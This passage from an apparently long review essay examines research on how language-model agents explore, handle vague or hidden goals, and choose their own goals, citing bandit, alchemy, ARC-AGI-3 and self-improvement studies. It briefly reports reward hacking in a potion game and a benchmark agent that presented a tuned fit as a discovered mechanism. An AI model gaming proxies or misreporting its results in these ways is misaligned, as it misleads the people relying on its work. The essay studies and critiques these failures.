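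Pan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning explains R1's success. Over the first 150 attempts, R1 wrote much more than GPT-4o before each choice, reviewing past attempts and predicting what new combinations would make. The explanation is plausible, though the two models differ in many other ways. They first released the study in January 2025 and revised it that May, so the ranking is out of date.

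### The claim that models choose too early

Pan and colleagues also looked inside the larger Llama model to see why it made so little use of empowerment. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. For each layer, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct the layer's activity using only a few of its units at a time, which often makes the units easier to interpret.

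Pan and colleagues then searched for the units that best tracked uncertainty and empowerment. The strongest correlation with uncertainty was 0.73, at layer 2, and the strongest with empowerment was 0.55, at layer 72. The unit that best predicted the model's choice was at layer 1. They conclude that the model may settle on a choice before it has processed empowerment, which they call thinking "too fast".

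The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Llama 3.1 70B runs all 80 of its layers before it produces a token, so information at layer 72 can still change the choice. Pan and colleagues' intervention suggests that it does, because switching off the empowerment unit reduced the choices that empowerment guided. An early unit could also predict the choice simply because it tracks how often the model has used an element. The model can work out that number from the record in its prompt, and the regression had already shown that it matters to the choice.

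The order of the layers could still matter indirectly. A model that answers immediately has only the last few layers to use what it computed at layer 72. If it reasons in writing first, it can write "a human could combine with many things", and that sentence then passes through every layer as the model continues. This would help explain why reasoning models did better, but Pan and colleagues didn't test it. They say the cause remains unclear, and neither changing the prompt nor adjusting the model's internal activity made a significant difference.

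### Exploring with no task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents no task, only a general instruction to explore and gather as much useful information as possible. They placed the agents in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextCraft, the simulated home, laboratory and crafting game from the transfer studies, and let each agent take up to 100 steps.

For each environment, the researchers listed checkpoints, such as places the agent could reach, important objects and ways to use them. *Exploration checkpoint coverage* is the share of these checkpoints that the agent finds. An agent that finds 7 of 20 has 35% coverage.

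To test whether the exploration was useful, they then put a summary of what the agent had found in Qwen3-4B's prompt and had the model attempt tasks in the same environment. Because the same model attempted the tasks every time, any difference in success came from the quality of the exploration. The table gives averages over the three environments.

| Explorer | Checkpoints found (%) | Change in later task success (points) |
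|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on task rewards | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task rewards | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Training on task rewards cut coverage by about ten points for both Qwen models. This is more direct evidence than the alchemy game provides, because it compares the same model before and after training. Much of the decline came from stopping early. Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 37 to 63 steps before training, depending on the environment, and 7 to 12 afterwards. But stopping early can't explain the whole decline, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B explored for longer than before (36 steps against 19) and still found slightly less.

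Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything, so not all models have this weakness. Its developer, Anthropic, also uses reinforcement learning, which suggests that training with rewards doesn't necessarily make a model explore poorly. The comparison can't show whether Claude did better because of its size, its data or the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

Poor exploration was worse than none, because a summary of a few aimless steps gave the second agent more to read and little it could use. Even Claude's exploration added only 8.6 points, but the second agent, Qwen3-4B, is a small model, and a more capable one might have made better use of the same information.

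Some exploration fails because the agent loses track of what it has already tried. *Playing With AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT playing Zork, a text adventure from 1977. ChatGPT opened a mailbox and read the leaflet inside, but later returned several times to open the empty mailbox. The paper suggests that models have trouble using information from the middle of a long transcript. If that's the reason, encouraging ChatGPT to explore more wouldn't help much, because it would still forget what it had found.

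### The bandit problem

Researchers often study exploration with a *multi-armed bandit*, an imaginary slot machine with several levers called arms. Each arm pays a random amount around a hidden average, and the player tries to earn as much as possible over a fixed number of pulls. *Regret* measures how much the player loses through poor choices. If the best arm averages 1.2 and the player pulls one that averages 1.0, that pull adds 0.2 to the regret.

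*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the record a model receives after 20 pulls. The first three columns below come from that example, and the last two show the results of applying *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a standard method.

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | UCB score, C = 0.5 | UCB score, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.249 | 0.62 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.89 | 2.73 |
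| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.78 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | 1.34 | 2.32 |

A *greedy* player always pulls the arm with the best average so far, which is arm 4. This may be a mistake, because arm 0 has had only one pull and might have been unlucky. UCB adds a bonus for arms that the player has tried less:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. The constant $C$ sets how much the player values exploration. With $C$ at 0.5, the method picks arm 4, as the greedy player does, but with $C$ at 2 it picks arm 0. The bonus is almost the same as the uncertainty score in the alchemy study.

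A bandit task gives a reward after every pull, so it isn't open-ended. It is still useful here because researchers know the best strategy and can see exactly how training changes a model's behavior.

### Greed before and after reward training

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that models can be greedy before any training on bandits. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms and the two larger ones 65%. Most of this exploration happened in the first ten pulls, after which the models kept returning to the best arm they had found. Without reasoning first, the models tried only about a quarter of the arms.

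The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when that action earned little reward. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to training on text prediction, which seems reasonable, since repeating a pattern often predicts text well. The largest model mostly did not do this but was still greedy.

Knowing the right strategy didn't solve the problem. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the correct arm in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it went on to pull that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.)

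They then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on bandit rewards. Regret fell, and after 30,000 updates the smallest model's coverage, the share of arms it tried, had risen by 12%. Coverage had dropped at first, so a shorter run would have suggested that training reduces exploration. The models were already greedy before this training, and the smallest became less greedy with it, so the study doesn't show that training on rewards makes models greedy.

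*When Greedy Wins* gives better evidence for the worry. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on games of 50 pulls and tested them on games of up to 300. They compared four kinds of training:

- The raw-reward model received whatever the arm paid.
- The regret-based model received a score from 0 to 1 for how good its chosen arm really was, which removes the luck from each pull.
- The UCB-matching model received 1 if it chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise.
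- The imitation model learned by SFT from written examples of UCB calculations.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of games in which the player never chose the best arm again from pull 50 onwards.

| Player | Average reward | Pulls on the best arm (%) | Best arm dropped by pull 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
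| Raw reward | 1.01 | 79.8 | 1.6 |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1 | 3.1 |
| UCB-matching reward | 1.05 | 85.7 | 7.8 |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3 | 6.2 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6 | 3.1 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7 | 25.0 |

All four kinds of training raised the average reward, but all four also led the model to give up on the best arm in some games, which it had never done before training. The percentages in the last column represent only a few of the 64 games. 7.8% is five games and 1.6% is one, while UCB itself failed in two. A clearer sign is that the model chose the best-looking arm in 78% to 85% of the first 50 pulls after training, up from 49% before.

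The UCB-matching model's written reasoning shows how this happened. Early in training, it wrote the correct UCB formula but made mistakes in the arithmetic. By the end, it nearly always used

$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N(a)+1)}{N(a)}}$$

The real UCB formula has $\log t$ in this place, so an arm's bonus grows while the player isn't pulling it, and the player eventually tries it again. In the model's version, the bonus depends only on that arm's own pulls. With $C$ at 0.5, the real bonus for an arm that stays at two pulls rises from 0.70 at pull 50 to 0.84 at pull 300. Under the learned formula it stays at 0.37, so two unlucky pulls can rule out a good arm for the rest of the game.

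Chen and colleagues attribute this to how UCB behaves. Late in a game, UCB's estimates for most arms have little uncertainty, so it usually picks the arm with the best average. A model can therefore match UCB's choices most of the time by being greedy, and the few pulls on which UCB explores contribute little to the total reward.

Greed can be reasonable when only a few pulls remain, because a player has little time to benefit from finding a better arm, and these models trained on games of just 50 pulls. The habit does more harm when a task goes on longer or a good option looks bad at first, as when a promising research idea fails in its first two experiments.

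### Narrower attempts in unfamiliar environments

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more likely to succeed on a single attempt while narrowing the range of things it tries. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this exploration collapse in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* They trained small models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The table shows how often the models succeeded on a single attempt, and at least once in eight attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

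| Model | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

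Single-attempt scores all rose with training. On FrozenLake, every eight-attempt score fell, some by a lot. Eight-attempt results on Sokoban were mixed, with two models improving, so the paper overstates the decline by calling it consistent. On ALFWorld and WebShop, both kinds of score improved.

According to the paper, models collapse when they can't interpret their input. The paper's measure of this is *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Sokoban boards, given to the model as rows of symbols, had a perplexity of 164, even though each square has only seven possible contents. ALFWorld descriptions, written in ordinary English, had a perplexity of 6.

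Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals cut the perplexity of Sokoban boards to about 20. Reinforcement learning then gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a success rate of 52.7% on one attempt, twice its rate with the plain boards. Allowing eight attempts raised the rate to only 53.9%, so the attempts still mostly succeeded or failed together.

### Training agents to explore

The easiest way to encourage exploration is to reward it. Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 whenever the model tried a new arm during training, which raised the share of arms it tried from 50% under ordinary reward training to 70%. Having the model sample every arm once at the start worked best and brought the largest model close to UCB, even without extra training. The model could evidently choose well once it had the information, and its main weakness was gathering it.

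Ye and colleagues trained agents with checkpoint coverage as the reward. One version learned only from exploration, and another alternated between tasks and exploration, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed successfully, first when the agent started the task immediately and then when it could explore beforehand.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
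|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploration training alone doubled Qwen3-4B's success on tasks, although the model never received a reward for completing one. Some of that gain may come from learning which commands work, which is useful for any task. Only the agents with exploration training consistently did better when they could explore first. Agents trained only on tasks usually did slightly worse when given that chance, so time to explore doesn't help unless the agent has learned how to use it.

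Exploration training also reduced repeated actions and helped agents recover from errors. In failed attempts, the repeated-action rate was 63% for the agent trained only on tasks and 25% for the agent trained on both tasks and exploration. The task-only agent never recovered from an error, while the agent trained on both recovered about 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues then changed ALFWorld by moving objects, adding distracting ones and altering what an action required. The agent trained on both lost less performance than the task-only agent, especially when it could explore before starting.

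These gains depend on a list of checkpoints, which Ye and colleagues could write because they knew what each environment contained. An open-ended task may have no such list. For example, nobody can list in advance what a scientist should notice in a new dataset. A poor list would teach the agent to look for the wrong things.

An agent can learn from prediction without such a list. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* tests a method called SPA that does this before reinforcement learning on the task. The model first plays without any particular training, describing what it sees and predicting what each action will do. The researchers then replace its descriptions and predictions with what really happened and train the model on the corrected records by supervised fine-tuning.

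With SPA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 59.8% on Sokoban in one attempt and 69.5% in eight, compared with 25.6% and 34.0% with reinforcement learning alone. On FrozenLake, it reached 70.9% and 75.0%. The paper points out that small models trained this way can beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. This is true for single attempts on these two puzzles, but GPT-OSS-20B did better over eight attempts, solving 84.4% of Sokoban puzzles and every FrozenLake puzzle.

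The prediction stage needs no score, which makes it attractive for open-ended work, but it needs an accurate record of what happened after each action. A computer game supplies this record automatically. An agent that rewrites a charity's fundraising strategy might wait a year to see the effects, and even then it would be hard to tell which change caused them.

Learned exploration does carry over to some new problems. The models in *When Greedy Wins* still did well in games six times as long as their training games. They also handled a change in rewards from a continuous range to simple wins and losses, or the reverse. Models trained with the UCB-matching reward transferred most reliably. The imitation model was less reliable. After training on games with rewards of only 0 or 1, it miscalculated when rewards were negative and often ignored its own results.

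This is transfer between similar tasks, since all these games had a fixed set of arms and gave a numerical reward after each pull. The changed version of ALFWorld also kept the same kinds of rooms and commands. A harder test would be to train an agent to explore in several games, then put it somewhere with no list of actions and no score to show progress, and compare what it discovered with what the untrained model and a group of people found in the same time.

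## Acting on goals that are vague, hidden or self-chosen

An agent that explores well can still fail because it doesn't know what it should achieve. The user may have described the goal vaguely, the environment may hide it, or the agent may have to choose one itself. The best agents can now work out the hidden goal of an unfamiliar game. Even strong models have trouble with vague goals. When researchers let several models choose their own goals in a simple game, most settled on one goal and rarely tried another.

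### Vague goals

A person told to "become a better physicist" has a direction but must decide what to study and how to measure progress. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six goals of this kind. Each agent had to improve a language model, either by training its weights or by changing its *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The agent chose the training data, wrote its own tests and decided when to run them. The researchers then scored the result on 520 expert-written test items the agent had never seen.

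The agents routinely completed training runs and harness edits, but training the weights seldom produced a stable improvement. The best harness any agent produced did worse than Qwen-Agent, an existing harness the researchers used as a reference.

Wu and colleagues trace the failures to agents often training on data that didn't match the goal and trusting narrow tests of their own. Suppose an agent takes "become a better physicist" to mean solving textbook problems about pulleys. It writes 50 of them, trains until it can answer them all, and concludes that it has succeeded. But it would make little or no progress on a hidden test that also covers designing experiments. Because the agent can't see its score on that test, it can't tell when more training is doing harm. In *Aspire*, further work sometimes erased earlier gains.

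Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, varied how much an agent knew about its goal. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in a very simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for summarising long histories. The agent had up to ten rounds of three hours each to improve itself. After each accepted change, the new version took over the work. There were three kinds of goal:

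- An open goal asked the agent to improve its capabilities in any direction it chose.
- A capability goal named reasoning, knowledge or tool use as the thing to improve.
- A benchmark goal named one standard test, and the agent could ask for its score on that test.

The table gives results on three tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical command-line tasks, and a task counts as passed if the agent completes it at least once in three tries. SimpleQA tests short factual questions, and Qu and colleagues used 500 of them. AIME 2026 has 30 competition maths problems. For the capability and benchmark goals, each column comes from a separate run aimed at that kind of task.

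| Goal | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | SimpleQA (%) | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 12.4 | 82.0 | 53.3 |
| Open | 9.0 | 77.2 | 56.7 |
| Capability | 14.6 | 88.0 | 53.3 |
| Benchmark, with feedback | 18.0 | 65.6 | 60.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, the score rises as the goal becomes more specific. The open, capability and benchmark runs passed 8, 13 and 16 of the 89 tasks, and the original system passed 11. These differences are small in absolute terms, and Qu and colleagues report only one improvement run for each goal. They tested every finished system three times on each item, which shows how much one system's answers vary but not how much a second improvement run might have differed.

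SimpleQA is the exception. The agent with the benchmark goal finished 16 points below its starting score, although it could have asked for its score along the way. Qu and colleagues don't explain this. With 500 questions, a few unlucky answers can't account for a drop that large, but it could still be one bad run. Their environment accepts any change that works technically, whether or not it helps, so an agent can end up worse than it started.

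The AIME results are another reason for caution. The agent's best score, 70.0%, came from the run meant to improve tool use, while the run meant to improve reasoning didn't raise the AIME score.

The open run's 9.0% on Terminal-Bench also doesn't show that the agent failed to follow its goal, because nobody had asked it to get better at command-line tasks. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 65.2% to 73.2%, the highest of any run with an open or capability goal. The capability goals also contained advice. The one for tool use mentioned planning, inspecting the workspace, recovering from failures and checking the result. An agent that improved after reading this may have benefited more from the tips than from knowing the goal.

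Every goal included preserving the agent's other abilities, which may have been the hardest part. In the knowledge run, the agent first changed its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. With the new harness, it then wrote 48 training examples and trained its own weights on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. But its GPQA Diamond score fell by 12 points over the whole run. An agent can test its factual knowledge by writing factual questions, but checking that nothing else has got worse requires testing all its other abilities.

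A more capable agent didn't reliably do better. Qu and colleagues also had two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, try to improve the same small system. With the open goal, Sol lowered the system's scores on all four tests. It made ten harness changes in 76 minutes of a possible 30 hours, which left little time to test whether any of them helped. Astra worked for about seven hours and raised two scores but lowered the other two.

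Nachkov and colleagues saw a simpler form of the problem in their agent, which ran on Qwen3-4B. It reliably followed long instructions that spelled out every step, but it failed when they gave it deliberately ambiguous requests. Sometimes it gave up too early, and at other times it didn't search the surrounding files for clues to what the user meant.

### Hidden goals

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize, tests whether a player can find a hidden goal. The player gets no instructions and very little feedback about success, and has to discover what its actions do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

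The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed for each level. A player's score depends on efficiency as well as success, so trying every possible action is a poor strategy.

Scores have risen quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared 7.8% with 99.9%. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, since both scores come from the Standard harness.

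The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories to fit in the prompt. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

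| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. So when it failed with the Standard harness, it was probably because it had lost track of what it had learned, not because it couldn't infer the goal. On the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, perhaps because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

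OpenAI had already seen this effect with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game after the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way.

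With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so its success didn't come from trying everything. The human median includes only people who finished the level.

Astra's notes also suggest that it was building a model of each game. It wrote down objects, positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to solve the maze, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

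### What a winning state makes easier

These results show that language models can work out an unstated goal by experimenting, at least in games like these. They don't show whether a model can pursue a goal with no definite end. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Reaching a level's winning state confirms the player's guess about the goal, and the player can use that knowledge on the next level. An agent that has to "improve at research" never gets such clear confirmation.

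Because a program can detect a winning state, developers can also train a model on similar games with an explicit reward. ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI did this with Astra. If OpenAI did, the high score would show that models can learn to find hidden goals when training rewards it, but would be weaker evidence that strategies from other tasks carry over.

Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, where the goals are hidden, but in *RSI-Env*, where the goal was open, it was unable to improve a small system across the board. The tasks differ in many ways, and the *RSI-Env* result comes from one run, but it shows that success with hidden goals doesn't guarantee success with vague ones.

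Scientific research often combines the two difficulties. A real mechanism exists, but the scientist gets no signal on finding it. *EurekaBench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover such mechanisms in fields including neuroscience and plasma physics. In a problem about zigzag foraging, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the response matched a target, then presented the result as the mechanism.

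*EurekaBench* concludes that agents are better at optimising a task than at running open-ended experiments to resolve uncertainty. In a foraging problem, the real goal was hard to measure, so the agent worked towards a target it could measure instead. Reaching that target isn't enough, because several mechanisms can produce the same response. A better experiment would test a condition in which two of those mechanisms would produce different results. In a navigation problem, the agent chose which neurons to read from without checking that they belonged to the relevant circuit.

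### Choosing among six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a short alchemy game to test what models do when they can choose a goal. The player sees six potions and chooses which one to make. Each needs two or four ingredients in the right order. After every attempt, the flask fills with the potion or stays empty. The recipes never change, and knowing some of them helps with others.

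After 12 practice attempts with assigned potions, the player makes 144 more attempts, choosing which potion to make each time. The player then takes a surprise test, making every potion four times without feedback. The test also includes two new potions whose recipes the player could work out from the others. Nobody offers the player a reward for learning the recipes.

Molinaro and colleagues compared the results of 175 people from an earlier experiment with 50 runs of each of five models. Four were general-purpose models. Other researchers had trained the fifth, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments so that it would behave more like people. The people played on a screen, and the models played through text that included a full record of earlier attempts.

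*Goal entropy* measures how widely a player spread its choices. If $p_i$ is the share of free attempts the player spent on potion $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of a player's choices is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 if they choose all six equally often. A player who chose one potion 140 times and another four times would score about 0.13. The table gives averages.

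| Player | Goal entropy | Same potion as last time (%) | Correct during free choice (%) | Correct in the surprise test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54 | 40 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53 | 70 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93 | 87 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93 | 7 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94 | 68 | 19 |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35 | 26 | 17 |

GPT-5 and Qwen usually found a recipe for one potion and kept making it. As a result, they succeeded much more often than people during free choice, when people made more mistakes because they moved on to potions they didn't yet know how to make. For the same reason, the models did much worse than people on the surprise test. Both models had a median score of 17%, which is what a player who knows exactly one of the six recipes would get.

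In every run, Claude most often chose the first potion on the list, and it kept choosing that potion even though it almost never made it correctly. Centaur's choices were nearly as varied as people's, but it learned little from them, so variety alone doesn't make an agent good at choosing goals.

A language model can do well here without any special instruction, as Gemini did. It learned almost every recipe and repeated itself about as often as people did. It did slightly worse than people on the two new potions (9% against 15%), although neither was good at working out those recipes.

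### Whether repeating a potion was a mistake

The instructions described a game about making potions and never asked the player to learn all the recipes. The only feedback was a full or empty flask. A player who wants full flasks should find an easy recipe and stick to it. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score should measure. The term seems a bit harsh, since nobody had told the models that the flask measured learning.

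People weren't told to learn everything either, yet most tried several potions. The game therefore shows a difference in what people and models tend to do when left alone. It is weaker evidence of what the models could do if asked to learn every recipe, a comparison that would have been easy to add.

A second game has an explicit aim, so it gives stronger evidence that some of the repetition was a mistake. Players try to fill as many fishing nets as possible in 300 rounds with crab, octopus or fish. Each net can hold only one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties it. Switching can still be worthwhile if the offers for the current kind have become poor, but people tend to stick with the current kind for too long.

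Claude stuck with the same animal far longer than people did. It changed animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those, although switching would often have earned more points. GPT-5 was also somewhat more persistent than people, while Gemini and Qwen were close to the human level. Centaur switched too readily and filled about 20 nets, compared with 39 for people. Qwen had been one of the most repetitive models in the potion game but wasn't unusually persistent here, so a model's behaviour in one game doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

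### Reasoning, personas and a newer model

Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, so its poor result may not represent the model in normal use. In a further test, they asked three models to reason through each choice in up to 100 words. They also told the models to act as university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit.

| Model | Goal entropy: original, reasoning, persona | Surprise test (%): original, reasoning, persona |
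|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51, 1.70, 1.56 | 99, 100, 98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12, 0.04, 0.08 | 22, 32, 23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20, 0.73, 0.20 | 19, 38, 20 |

With reasoning, Qwen's entropy more than tripled and its test score doubled, though both stayed far below the human averages. GPT-5's test score rose by ten points, but it became even more likely to choose the same potion. The paper describes the effect of reasoning as small, which is fair for GPT-5's choice of goals but understates the change in Qwen. A hundred words of reasoning is much less than a reasoning model often writes, and the models couldn't see their earlier reasoning on later attempts.

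Prompting the models to behave like a student hardly affected GPT-5 or Qwen. It made Gemini less like people in one respect, causing it to rotate through all six potions about ten times per run on average, compared with twice for people.

The researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with medium reasoning effort on a website that reproduced the human version of the game, including the original instructions. The model's goal entropy was 0.30, it repeated the last potion 84% of the time, and it scored 18% on the surprise test. So the problem isn't limited to GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting or to the text version of the game.

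But GPT-5.4 failed differently from GPT-5, which kept making a potion it had learned. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same choices whether or not they worked. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could come from trouble reading or operating the website. These models are also no longer the latest, and newer ones may not share the weakness, given that Gemini succeeded.

### An agent that set its own tasks

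Nachkov and colleagues gave their Qwen3-4B agent much more freedom than the player has in the potion game, which only involves choosing from a list. The agent could read and write files and run code, and it worked in the folder that contained its own program. When no user gave it a task, it had to invent one. It then solved the task and could save notes in a file for the next run.

When left alone for several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator and a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It also wrote programs that check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several that check for square and perfect numbers. These programs resemble exercises in a beginner's programming course, and they don't build towards anything larger.

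The agent also didn't explore the files around it unless its instructions encouraged it to. When they did, it often got stuck rereading the same files. A user could steer it towards more novel tasks, but the change lasted only briefly because the agent didn't save the user's advice.

Nachkov and colleagues report these observations without counts or a comparison model. Qwen3-4B is also very small, and a larger model might well choose more interesting projects. The study is useful mainly because they could see where the repetition came from in particular cases.

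### Explanations for poor choices

Nachkov and colleagues suggest that their model had probably never been trained to come up with tasks. If that's the main problem, training a model to choose what to do should help, and *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. In one of its tests, an agent can run a limited number of simulated physics experiments and must propose the law behind them. A program then checks the law against data the agent hasn't seen. Across 100 matched tasks, an agent trained to choose what to investigate next beat the untrained version on 65, lost on 26 and tied on nine.

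The trained agent also worked differently. A language model judged from the transcripts that the agent revised its proposed mechanism in 51% of cases, up from 22%, and ran an experiment that could separate rival explanations in 28%, up from 15%. However, perfect scores rose only from eight to ten, so most of the improvement came from laws that were closer to the truth but still incomplete.

This supports the idea that choosing well is a skill models can learn. It doesn't show that the same training would help an agent choose a worthwhile goal, because the physics task already sets the goal, which is to find the law. The paper also describes an agent that raised a visible quality score by collecting broader data, but the new data no longer distinguished between the competing laws. An agent trained to pursue small gains in such a score could learn to prefer experiments like this, although the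 paper says its evidence can't establish that.

The most natural explanation for the calculators and prime checkers is that models fall back on common training tasks. Programming lessons often include programs like these, so a model that predicts a likely task will often produce one. But this doesn't explain the results of the potion game. Molinaro and colleagues replaced all the potions and ingredients with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", none of which names a common training task, and GPT-5 still repeated its last choice 99% of the time.

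A habit of repeating what succeeds is a more convincing explanation for GPT-5 and Qwen, which found something that worked and stayed with it, much as the greedy models did in the bandit experiments. It can't explain the behavior of Claude or GPT-5.4, which also repeated choices that failed. These two models may have been copying the pattern in their own record of past attempts, like the smallest model that Schmied and colleagues tested on bandit problems.

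None of this shows that reward training caused the repetition, because Molinaro and colleagues didn't test the base models behind the five they compared.

Poor memory explains some failures. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, then set itself the same one in the next run. It produced its most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to save together the task, what it had done and the outcome. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence, since changing what Astra could remember raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning effort.

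Memory doesn't explain the potion results. The models had a full record of the game in their prompts and still chose the same potion. When Molinaro and colleagues cut the record to between 12 and 120 attempts, the models' choice of goals barely changed. The persona results suggest that changing the prompt isn't enough either, but telling a model to pretend to be a student is a weak test of that. A better test would be to tell the models that every recipe might matter later.

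Failures on vague goals need a further explanation, because the agents in *RSI-Env* kept a journal and saved their work between rounds, yet still made changes that lowered their scores. Except with the benchmark goal, they had no reliable way to tell whether a change had helped. The same weakness led agents in *Aspire* to trust tests that were too narrow. Even a reliable score may not be enough, because the benchmark run did badly on SimpleQA. People given a vague assignment would normally ask for guidance, and Qu and colleagues suggest studying whether occasional human guidance on goals and experiments would help agents.

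## Reward models, rubrics and judges as substitutes for a reward

An agent without a score often can't tell whether its last change helped, so developers build a scorer for the task. They can fit one to people's preferences, have a language model grade answers against a rubric, trace that grade back to individual words, or read a score from a model's internal activity. Each method produces a number that can be used for training, but the number is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for quality. A model trained against a proxy for long enough can get worse at the task itself.

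### Reward models fitted to preferences

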